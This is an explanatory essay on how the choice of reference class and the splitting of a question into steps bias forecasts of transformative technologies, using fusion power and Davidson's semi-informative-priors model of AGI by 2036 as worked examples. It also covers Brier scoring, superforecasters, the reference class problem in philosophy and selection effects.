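# How reference-class choice and argument decomposition bias forecasts of transformative technologies

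## Base rates, reference classes and arguments in steps

A transformative technology is one that would change work and society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. There have been very few, so forecasters have almost no direct precedents for estimating how likely a new technology is to be transformative. Instead, they usually either compare it with a wider set of past cases or split the question into parts, judge each part and combine the answers. Either method can change the forecast a lot, even when the forecaster has learned nothing new about the technology.

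Suppose the question is whether fusion power, which generates electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, will transform the economy within 20 years. (The figures here are invented.) One forecaster collects 50 earlier technologies that serious people had promoted as revolutionary. Two of them transformed the economy within 20 years of reaching a similar stage, so he answers 4%. Another forecaster ignores other technologies and splits the question into three steps. She gives a 60% chance that somebody will build a plant that reliably sells power to the grid, a 50% chance that such power would then undercut its rivals, and a 40% chance that cheap fusion power would then transform the economy before the 20 years are up. She multiplies the three and answers 12%, which is three times his estimate, though they could agree on every fact about fusion.

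### The outside view

The man with the list of 50 took the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. His list is a reference class, the set of past cases with which he compares the new one. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, here 2 in 50. The inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. Some writers use the terms more loosely. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people also use "outside view" to mean taking other people's opinions into account.

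In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced the distinction to a committee he ran in the 1970s. He had persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools should teach judgment and decision making, and had assembled a team to design the course and write its textbook. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

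He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox thought that about 40% of them had never finished. The rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team as slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

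Fox's written estimate had been well within the optimistic range. He knew the record of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast until somebody asked. Kahneman thinks the team extrapolated from its first chapters, which were easier than the rest and which it wrote when commitment was at its peak. Nobody could have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that followed, but some such trouble was always likely.

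The story is weak evidence because it concerns one project and a record drawn from one man's memory. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke, and argues for the outside view on the general ground that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a study that gives the outside view some experimental support. When new college students were asked how they would do relative to others in their subject, they expected on average to beat 84% of them. A second group first had to state their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average rating was 20% lower, though still too high.

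Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large building projects, turned the outside view into a procedure, reference class forecasting, with three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects. It has to be broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the comparison to be fair.
2. Work out from reliable data how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

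He reports that the actual costs of rail projects exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7%. A planner with a budget of 1 billion for an ordinary railway line would therefore start from about 1.45 billion, and only then ask what is unusual about this line.

How far the planner should move away from the class average is a separate matter, and Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, had already proposed a rule for it. Their example is a publisher who expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. Suppose that, shown two manuscripts, the publisher can pick the better seller 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough index of predictive skill that is 0 for a coin-tosser and 1 for someone who is always right. The publisher should keep that fraction of the gap between the hunch and the average:

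4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

Kahneman and Tversky offered this as a suggestion for better practice, and said plainly that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

The problem is that the 4,000 depends on which class the forecaster chooses. The same book is a hardback novel, a book on a certain topic and the latest work of a certain author, and each of those classes has its own average. If this author's earlier books had sold 15,000 copies each, the same rule with the same hunch would give 13,200. Kahneman and Tversky point out that the widest class supplies the most data but mixes books that have little in common, while the author's own books are the most natural comparison but may be too few to cover the range of possible sales. In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman advised forecasters to try several classes, to take some comfort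 if the results agree and to think harder if they don't. Philosophers and working forecasters still dispute whether any class is the right one.

Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology than for a road or a bridge, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any on record. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of a question with little or no relevant record. As a partial remedy, they suggested changing the quantity being compared. Development projects in different fields may not have comparable costs, but their percentage cost overruns can be compared because overruns reflect how realistically people plan. The fusion example makes a similar change by using the class "technologies that serious people had promoted as revolutionary", which turns a question about fusion into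 one about how often such promotion proves right. A forecaster who chose new energy sources as the class would have counted different cases.

### Splitting a question into parts

The forecaster who answered 12% used decomposition, which means she split the question into parts, judged each one and combined the answers by a rule. If she had named a probability for the whole question without splitting it, she would have made a direct estimate.

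Her rule depends on conditional probability, the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Call the working plant A, power that undercuts its rivals B, and the transformed economy C. The chain rule of probability is then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and her figures give 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Out of 100 equally likely futures, the plant works in 60. Fusion power undercuts its rivals in half of those, or 30, and the economy transforms in 40% of those 30, or 12. The middle factor is 30 out of 60. If she had instead estimated how many of all 100 futures contain cheap fusion power, she would have answered 30%, and multiplying by 0.3 would have counted twice the risk that the plant never works. The rule is exact, but her inputs are judgments, and errors in them can compound.

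The product also covers only the futures in which all three steps happen. If fusion could transform the economy without ever becoming cheap, perhaps by powering something that no other source can power, that path needs an estimate of its own. Questions with several paths to the same result call for a different rule. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is 1 minus the chance that none of them does:

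P(A or B or C) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B given not A) × P(not C given neither A nor B)

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a building is finished on time only if there is no delay in materials, no strike and no freak weather. If the chances of these disturbances are 10%, 15% and 20%, then, assuming they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or about 61%, and the chance of at least one is about 39%. Adding the three chances would give 45%, which is too high because it counts projects with several disturbances more than once.

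The assumption of independence also matters. Storms delay deliveries, so if the materials arrive on time, the weather has probably been good. Suppose the materials have a 10% chance of arriving late. If they arrive on time, the chance of a strike is 12%, and if there is also no strike, the chance of freak weather is 10%. The chance of at least one disturbance is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.88 × 0.9, or about 29%.

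Kahneman and Tversky used the building example to explain why plans run late. Each possible disturbance looks unlikely, and people do not intuitively combine the small chances, so even a planner who goes through the plan item by item is too optimistic. They recommended asking how long such projects usually take. But a forecaster who breaks a question into steps need not take the inside view at every step. The fusion forecaster could have looked up how often first-of-a-kind power plants have led to commercial ones and used that base rate for one of her factors. She would still have had to choose a reference class for that factor, with the same difficulty in deciding which one to use.

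### Scoring forecasts

This arithmetic doesn't settle whether 4% or 12% is closer to the truth. To judge that, we would want to see how each forecaster or method did on earlier questions, which requires a way to score probabilities. The standard one comes from weather forecasting, where *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) addressed the long-running argument over how to grade forecasters.

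The Brier score is the squared error of a probability forecast, and lower is better. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 75% on an event that then happens. The error is 1 − 0.75 on "yes" and 0 − 0.25 on "no", and the sum of their squares is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 1.125. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens, and the worst possible score is 2. Many studies count only one of the two squared errors, which halves every score and makes 1 the worst, so scores from different studies can be compared only once they are on the same scale. On either version, forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe.

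Mellers and colleagues used the score in a tournament on world politics run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Their study covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events over two years. Some participants received training that included advice to look for comparison classes and take the outside view. The same research group, known as the Good Judgment Project, introduced the term superforecaster for someone with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the group gave the title each year to the top 2% of its volunteers and put them in teams together for the next year.

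*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. If they had topped the rankings only by luck, their accuracy should have slipped back towards the average the following year. Membership of an elite team may have helped them, so the result does not isolate individual talent. The questions were also geopolitical and resolved during the tournament, so the result provides little direct evidence about forecasts of what a new technology will do over 20 years.

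If fusion has not transformed the economy after 20 years, the 4% forecast scores about 0.003 and the 12% forecast about 0.029. That one outcome could not show which forecaster had judged the odds better, since both thought a transformation unlikely. Telling them apart would take many resolved questions of the same kind, which weather forecasters have. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which meteorologists' stated uncertainty about the next day's temperature matched their rate of error quite precisely, and they credit the constant repetition of the task and the prompt feedback.

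Nobody who forecasts transformative technologies gets feedback like that. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to estimate long-term risks to humanity, including risks from AI. Only 38 of the 172 questions have known outcomes, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Those 38 were short-term questions on topics such as renewable energy and progress on AI benchmarks, and the long-range questions remain open. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall on the short-term questions.

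Most forecasts of transformative technologies have not yet resolved, so the evidence of bias has to come largely from elsewhere. Some comes from questions that did resolve, usually on shorter-term or more ordinary subjects, and readers have to judge how well those findings apply to transformative technologies. The rest comes from inconsistent answers. If someone directly estimates a 4% chance for fusion, but their answers for a complete set of steps and paths combine to 12%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. A researcher can detect this without waiting 20 years, but can't tell from the mismatch alone which number is wrong or whether both are.

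## How the choice of reference class changes a forecast

Most cases belong to several reference classes, and each can give the forecast a different starting point. *Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of predicting how long Kim Jong Un will live. Men in North Korea have a life expectancy of 68. In Kim's family, a brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators of small countries are another reference class, with a different record. The closest comparison might be with dictators who have nuclear weapons and know that rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, but Kim is the only member of that class.

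### Why no theory of probability avoids the choice

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the reference class problem. They have usually treated it as a problem for frequentism, the theory that a probability is the share of cases in a class in which the outcome occurs. Under frequentism, Kim can have a different probability of reaching 70 for each class he belongs to, and the theory provides no way to choose between them. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that rival theories of probability have the same problem in other forms.

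The classical theory defines a probability as the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so somebody has to decide which cases are equally possible. A standard example is a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 1 metre. If all edge lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have edges under 50 centimetres. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do, because a cube with a 50-centimetre edge has an eighth of the largest volume.

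In the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that probability changes with the evidence and the language used to describe the evidence. In the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. But the same set-up can be described in many ways, and the tendency may differ depending on whether a toss is described as "a coin toss" or "a coin toss with exactly this force and spin".

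Subjectivists, who take probabilities to be degrees of belief, seem to avoid choosing a reference class if their only rule is that a person's beliefs must be consistent with each other. Hájek objects that such a theory permits almost any probability and doesn't explain why probability should guide anyone's decisions. He calls these accounts "no-theory" theories. A subjectivist who adds a substantive rule, such as that beliefs should match known frequencies, has to say which class the frequencies should come from.

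Hájek separates a metaphysical question from an epistemological one. The metaphysical question is what the event's one true probability is, and he thinks it disappears once conditional probability is taken as basic. The chance that Kim reaches 70 given that he is a North Korean man can then differ from the chance given that he is a dictator, without contradiction. The epistemological question is which of these conditional probabilities a person should rely on. Hájek concedes that this question, the one that matters to a forecaster, remains. Describing Kim by everything known about him doesn't answer it, because the resulting class has only one member and no past outcomes to count.

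Later work has mostly narrowed the problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the difficulty remains even if probabilities are read as degrees of belief, because the hard part is deciding which objective facts should constrain those beliefs. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper on statistics and machine learning, gives more reason for hope when someone makes many predictions at once. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can check which way of grouping them predicts claims best. But the paper also argues that purely statistical tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case, and a forecast about one unprecedented technology is an individual case.

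### A model that turns a class into a forecast

Showing how much the choice of reference class matters requires a model that converts a class into a probability. Davidson (2021) built one in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He used it to forecast when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human.

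Davidson deliberately used very little information. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which is usually taken as the start of AI research. Since then, this person has received only annual figures on the researchers, computing power and time that have gone into AI, and the news that nobody has built AGI yet. The model ignores how capable AI systems have become, which Davidson listed among its weaknesses. His figures were not meant to reflect all the evidence available even in 2021, so they are useful today as a record of how the method behaves.

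The model treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Because the chance is unknown, each failed year lowers the forecaster's estimate of it. The forecaster starts with the first-trial probability, written 1/N, which is the chance that the first year of serious research produces the technology.

She also has to decide how quickly failures should change her mind. In Davidson's preferred setting, which he calls one virtual success, she starts as if she had already seen one success and N − 1 failures. After n real failures, she has one success in N + n trials, so she estimates the chance of success in the coming year as 1/(N + n).

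To find the chance of success within the next m years, she first works out the chance that all of them fail:

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

The top of each fraction after the first cancels the bottom of the one before. What remains is (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1), and subtracting it from 1 gives

P(success within m years) = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

Davidson counted 64 failed years up to 2020 and asked about the 16 years to the end of 2036. With N = 300, the formula gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. Other values of N give very different results from the same history:

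| First-trial probability | Chance for the next year, after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

The top row uses the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only the number of days it has risen so far. The rule assumes that every possible value of the unknown chance is equally likely at the start. For AGI, this seemingly cautious assumption implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody familiar with ambitious research projects would have believed that in 1956. Davidson points out that correcting the early optimism also lowers the forecast for 2036.

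Another defect of Laplace's rule is that its forecast depends on the length of a trial. If a trial is two years long instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls from 91% to 83%, and if it is one month long, the chance rises to 99%. Davidson avoids this by choosing the first-trial probability to match a set chance of success over a fixed period, such as 10% in the first 20 years. Shorter trials then each have a lower chance of success, which cancels the effect of having more of them.

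The formula also implies that, before any failures, the chance of success within the first N − 1 years is exactly one half. Someone who chose N = 300 in 1956 thought it as likely as not that AGI would arrive by 2255. Davidson concludes that, within his framework, a forecast below about 5% for AGI by 2036 comes mainly from believing, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The 64 years without success contribute much less. With N = 300, they lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364.

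For the same reason, other debatable inputs matter much less when N is large. A forecaster might start counting in 1800, with the industrial revolution, or in 2000, roughly when enough computing power to run a human brain may have become affordable. Under Laplace's rule, the forecast for 2036 is 7% with the 1800 start and 43% with the 2000 start. With N = 300, the forecasts are 3.0% and 4.8%. When N is large, the choice of reference class, which determines N, therefore affects the forecast more than the starting date does.

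### Four classes and the values drawn from them

Davidson used four classes that might be relevant. He drew a value or a limit for the first-trial probability from each and weighted the results by how relevant each class seemed. The fourth column of this table shows the result of applying the formula above to his values.

| Reference class | How Davidson got from the class to a number | First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 | His view of the class |
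|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop | He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most informative |
| Possible future technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | He supposed that fields were working on ten transformative technologies and expected fewer than 0.5, or more strictly 0.25, to succeed in ten years | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly informative |
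| Technological developments that transformed work and society | He assumed two in history, with a yearly chance proportional to the pace of technological progress | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year | About 1/170 | About 6.4% | Least informative |

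Reference classes with better data tend to be less relevant to AGI. Davidson considered the data on mathematical conjectures the best of the four classes, but doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. The class of transformative developments contains the right kind of case but has very few members, and he acknowledged that perhaps none of them had an effect comparable to AGI's.

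The widest gap between estimates is within a single class. Davidson drew both a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50 from the record of ambitious technologies, so the forecast for 2036 can triple without a change of class. Anyone who reports "the base rate for ambitious technologies" has already chosen between estimates like these. The conservative one is meant to allow for the fact that Davidson's list contains only successes.

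Davidson chose these classes because they gave him usable numbers, and said they were not necessarily the most relevant. Reviewers suggested others, including very hard ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. A forecaster who thought AGI belonged with those might well choose N = 3,000, which gives 0.5%. Davidson had no formula for combining his four classes. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and thought that people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Varying 1/300 by a factor of three in each direction gives forecasts from 1.6% to 8.9%.

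Davidson then considered counting trials in units other than calendar years. If progress comes from research effort, a trial could be a 1% increase in the total work researchers have done. If it comes from computing power, a trial could be a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system so far. He expected both quantities to grow quickly, so the 16 years to 2036 would contain unusually many trials. His central estimate rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation.

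Davidson's all-things-considered estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 8%. He initially gave 30% weight to each of the three ways of counting trials and 10% to AGI being impossible. He set these weights by intuition and encouraged readers to substitute their own. Low-end inputs gave a probability of 1%, and high-end inputs gave 18%. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) is a guide to the model by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. It identifies the reference classes and the upward adjustments for other kinds of trial as the model's most important parts.

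### Mixing classes instead of picking one

A forecaster who can't decide between reference classes can give each a weight and update the weights using the historical record. Suppose three classes imply N = 50, N = 300 and N = 1,000, and she thinks them equally good. The plain average of their forecasts for 2036 is 6.0%. But the classes also gave different chances of the failures seen so far. The chance of n failures in a row is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n), so 64 failures were fairly likely under the pessimistic classes and somewhat less likely under the optimistic one.

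Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each starting weight by the chance that the class gave to what actually happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

| N | Starting weight | Chance of 64 failures | New weight | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/3 | 49/113 = 43% | 20% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 1/3 | 299/363 = 82% | 37% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 1/3 | 999/1,063 = 94% | 43% | 1.5% |

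The weighted forecast is 0.20 × 12.4% + 0.37 × 4.2% + 0.43 × 1.5%, or about 4.7%. In his final estimate, Davidson applied the same kind of updating to whole versions of the model.

This procedure protects well against classes that are far too optimistic. If the forecaster adds Laplace's rule as a fourth option with equal starting weight, a plain average rises to 9.5%, but the updated mixture changes only slightly, to 4.8%. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of 64 straight failures was only 1 in 65, so the rule loses nearly all its weight.

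It protects much less well against classes that are too pessimistic. If the fourth option has N = 10,000 instead, the mixture falls from 4.7% to 3.3%, and the new class gains weight because it made a long run of failures likely. Sixty-four years is too short to distinguish a technology that takes a thousand years from one that takes ten thousand. A forecaster can therefore lower the answer by adding classes of extremely hard problems, and the record so far will do little to correct this. Only her starting weights can limit the effect, and she has to set those by judging how relevant each class is, which is the original reference class problem.

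### The dispute over weak reference classes

Manheim, who has taken part in forecasting tournaments as a superforecaster, thinks the choice of class always depends on a model of how the world works. His example is a forecast of Tesla's share price six months ahead. Over the previous year the price had been between $200 and $1,000 90% of the time, but it now stood at $1,800, so its recent record was a poor guide. Other car makers were no better a guide, and hardly any other shares had risen ninefold in a year. Manheim instead looked at options, whose prices reflect how far traders expect a share to move. He says that in the tournaments this approach easily beat superforecasters who built their own models from historical prices.

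That is his recollection, not a controlled comparison, and nobody trades options on the arrival of a new technology. Still, the example shows how a model can make it easier to choose a reference class. If share prices move roughly at random from their current level, a forecaster needs to know how much such shares fluctuate, and the past level of the price hardly matters.

There is no agreed model of that kind for AI. Manheim guessed that the economist Robin Hanson would compare AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, might instead choose the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match the recent pace of computers. Manheim advised consulting several models. Some readers asked how to choose between them, and one offered $100 for a solution. Another noted that the set of possible classes has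 no clear boundary, so a forecaster who spreads weights over the few that come to mind will be too confident. Manheim replied that weights were better than nothing, but that in difficult fields he expected combining causal understanding with reference classes to work better than only searching for better classes.

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) objected to how loosely people used the term. From his memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed uses that included extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He argued that tournament research had given reference class forecasting a good reputation, and that people were using that reputation to support methods the research had not tested. He proposed that they drop the phrase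 and name the method they were using. He cited Davidson, who used four reference classes, as an example of someone who could show the actual comparison when asked.

Yudkowsky wanted a stricter standard for using the phrase "reference class". If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other, he said, the forecaster is drawing an analogy. In his view, the experiments that favour the outside view drew new cases from the same source as the old ones. For example, a forecaster might predict how late someone will finish buying Christmas presents this year from how late they finished in earlier years. Kokotajlo accepted the point and added analogy to his list as a separate method. The test is useful, but a forecaster can pass it by grouping technologies that have little in common, because a new case fits more easily into a more varied class.

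Some commenters defended the broader usage. One reviewer said remembering to take the outside view often made his beliefs more accurate, and that misuse was a poor reason to abandon a helpful term. Another thought the two lists reflected a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, but didn't think this made either more reliable. Kokotajlo stood by his proposal.

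A stronger defence of weak reference classes is that most people reason badly about complicated social questions when they rely on a detailed causal story, so even a loose comparison may improve their forecasts. Tournament forecasters also had to choose among many possible classes, with no rule for doing so, and the best of them still did well. Davidson similarly thought each of his four arguments was fairly weak but believed that together they could show which values were reasonable.

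The discussion of Kokotajlo's post included an example that supports this view. Some people had argued that AI systems reached the intelligence of insects just as computers reached the processing power of insect brains, so human-level AI should arrive along with human-level computing power. A defender of the outside view pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had dated insect-level AI to the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had dated it to around 1990. The defender took these earlier judgments as a reason to distrust the new one, whatever the details of the argument. Another commenter suspected that Bostrom's remark was only a joke about how limited early AI was, in which case it didn't belong in the reference class.

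The tournament evidence comes mostly from short-term questions about politics, so it gives this defence only limited support. Davidson's results suggest a more modest use for weak classes, which give good grounds for rejecting a 91% chance in the first decade of research but not for choosing between 2% and 9%.

### Whether AI belongs with electricity

The same disagreement has continued over how AI will affect the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people should think of AI as they think of earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They called AI "normal" to reject the picture of it as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. A normal technology in their sense can still be important, since electricity changed almost every industry. Kokotajlo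 had used the same comparisons in 2021 as an example of analogy, imagining a speaker torn between treating AI as a technology and treating it as a new intelligent species.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is how slowly such technologies spread. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central generating stations opened. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came when they redesigned the building and the work around many small motors, which also required new skills and new ways of managing people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect its economic effects to unfold over decades.

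This forecast is about a different event from Davidson's. He asked when somebody would develop AGI, and the record of electricity concerns what happens after an invention works. A person could accept a high chance of AGI by 2036 and still expect the economy to take decades to change. Davidson's class of transformative developments is also narrower, with only two events in all of history, while Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison admits the many technologies that had a smaller effect. The forecast is supposed to help find out whether AI will be as disruptive as the industrial revolution or only as disruptive as electricity, so a forecaster who picks either class has assumed some of the answer.

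In 2025, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the comparison leaves out what is distinctive about AI. They pointed out that many professionals had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. They also argued that AI could speed up AI research, whereas electric motors could not speed up the invention of better motors.

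*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a May 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts the comparison between AI and earlier technologies but disputes that it is comforting. Slow adoption does not guarantee a good outcome for the people affected. Power looms took decades to spread through the British textile industry and still destroyed the livelihoods of handloom weavers. A reference class chosen to estimate the speed of adoption may therefore be reassuring about speed but not about harm.

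Forecasters can agree that electrification took about 40 years to bring its economic benefits but disagree about what that implies for AI. The delay happened because people had to redesign factories, learn new skills and decide to spend the money. If AI systems can do much of that work themselves, the old delay is weak evidence about how long AI will take. But if managers, regulators and customers still have to approve each change, AI may spread at something closer to the old pace. Evidence about how particular industries adopt AI is more relevant to that disagreement than a longer list of past technologies.

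## What goes wrong when a technology is picked for its potential impact

A list of past technologies can also mislead through a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way people pick cases is related to the outcome they want to estimate. Forecasts of transformative technologies are especially prone to this. People almost always ask for forecasts about technologies that might be enormously important rather than ones drawn at random, and the comparisons that come to mind are with technologies that became famous.

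Selection bias distorts these forecasts in four ways. A list of past successes makes success look too likely. A list of technologies that changed the world makes it look as though promising technologies usually change the world. Someone who picks the most promising of several candidates will probably overestimate it. A collection of famous mistakes pushes a forecast up if sceptics made them and down if enthusiasts did.

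### Lists of successes

Davidson's list of 11 ambitious technologies, which he considered the most informative class for AGI, has the first of these defects. The technologies' median completion time of 75 years corresponds to N = 76, or a first-trial probability of 1/76. After n years of failure, his formula for the probability of success within the next m years is m/(N − 1 + n + m). With n = 64 and m = 16, this gives 16/(75 + 64 + 16), or about 10%, for AGI by the end of 2036.

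That calculation treats the 11 successes as if they were the only attempts. Davidson tried to correct for the missing failures in his conservative estimate, which assumes a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years:

100/(N − 1 + 100) = 0.25, so N = 301

This rounds to his figure of 1/300 and lowers the forecast for 2036 to 4.2%. His optimistic estimate of 1/50 assumes a 50% chance in the first 50 years. His lower limit of 1/3000 comes from requiring a chance of at least 3% in 100 years, or 1% in 30.

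He chose the 25% by judgment because he had no count of the failures, but it implies a rough number of them. The median of the 11 completion times is 75 years, so at least six of the technologies took 75 years or less. With N = 300, an attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding in that time, so six successes suggest about 30 attempts, assuming that all of them had 75 years to succeed. The list would then leave out about 19 attempts that failed or are still going. With N = 50, the chance is 60% and six successes suggest only ten attempts, fewer than the list contains, so the optimistic estimate makes no allowance for missing failures. If there had been 100 attempts, the same arithmetic would give an N of nearly 1,200 and a forecast for 2036 of about 1.3%.

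A list of successes can also distort estimates of how long success takes. A field that began 60 years ago can appear on the list only if it reached its goal within 60 years. Leaving out slower fields that began at the same time makes progress look too fast. But people may not think of a goal as ambitious if a field reached it within five years, and leaving out such goals makes progress look too slow. It is hard to say which error is larger.

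A better list would start from goals instead of achievements. Davidson suggested collecting goals that were as central to their fields as AGI is to AI research, then counting how many the fields achieved, but he left that work to others.

### Technologies chosen for their effects

People usually define a transformative technology by its effect on the world. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews four existing definitions of transformative AI and calls all of them somewhat ambiguous. Two of them refer to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Nobody can be sure that a technology meets a definition based on its effect until that effect has happened.

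Steam, electricity and computing are all known to have transformed the economy, but a forecaster doesn't yet know whether a new technology will. If she uses them as its reference class, the base rate is 100% and can't help her estimate the new technology's chances. The class is still useful for questions that assume success, such as how long the change will take.

To estimate whether a new technology will transform the economy at all, the forecaster needs a class that she could have identified in advance, such as technologies that serious people claimed would be transformative when they were at a comparable stage. Suppose there have been 1,000 technologies at that stage and 20 of them proved transformative. (These figures are invented.) Serious people made such claims about 80% of the 20, which is 16 technologies, and about 10% of the other 980, which is 98. The chance that a technology with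 such a claim behind it proves transformative is

16/(16 + 98) = 14%

The claim is informative, because it raises the probability that a technology is transformative from 2% to 14%. Most of the claims are still false, though. A transformative technology is eight times as likely as an ordinary one to attract such a claim, but there are far more ordinary technologies.

Further evidence can change this probability quickly. Suppose the new technology has a working prototype, and that among technologies that attracted bold claims, 50% of the transformative ones and 5% of the others had a comparable prototype at this stage. That leaves 8 of the 16 and about 4.9 of the 98, so the probability rises to 8/12.9, or 62%. Any evidence that is ten times as likely for a transformative technology as for the others has the same effect, because only the ratio between the two percentages matters.

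The answer also depends heavily on how freely people make bold claims:

| Share of ordinary technologies that attract bold claims | Chance of being transformative, given a claim | Chance after evidence ten times likelier for a real case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62% | 94% |
| 10% | 14% | 62% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 25% |

If investors and journalists describe half of all new technologies as revolutionary, the description is very weak evidence of a technology's impact. To use such claims, a forecaster has to know how selective the people making them are.

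She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If people made the claims because there was a prototype, then most technologies with such claims will have had one, and finding one tells her little more. The stage at which a claim was made matters too. Predicting that electricity would be important took much less foresight once electric lighting and motors were in use, so including claims from that period would make early claims look more reliable than they were.

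The fusion forecaster who counted 2 successes among 50 technologies promoted as revolutionary used the right kind of reference class, but his 4% success rate is only as reliable as his list. If he wrote the list from memory, he probably included the most famous successes and the most embarrassing failures, and left out technologies that people promoted for a few years and then forgot.

### The most promising of several candidates

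A funder or government that assesses many technologies and then concentrates on the one with the highest estimated impact will tend to be disappointed. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this problem in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. The top candidate usually ranks first partly on merit and partly because the errors in its estimate happened to be favourable. The highest estimate is therefore too high on average, even if the estimation method is unbiased.

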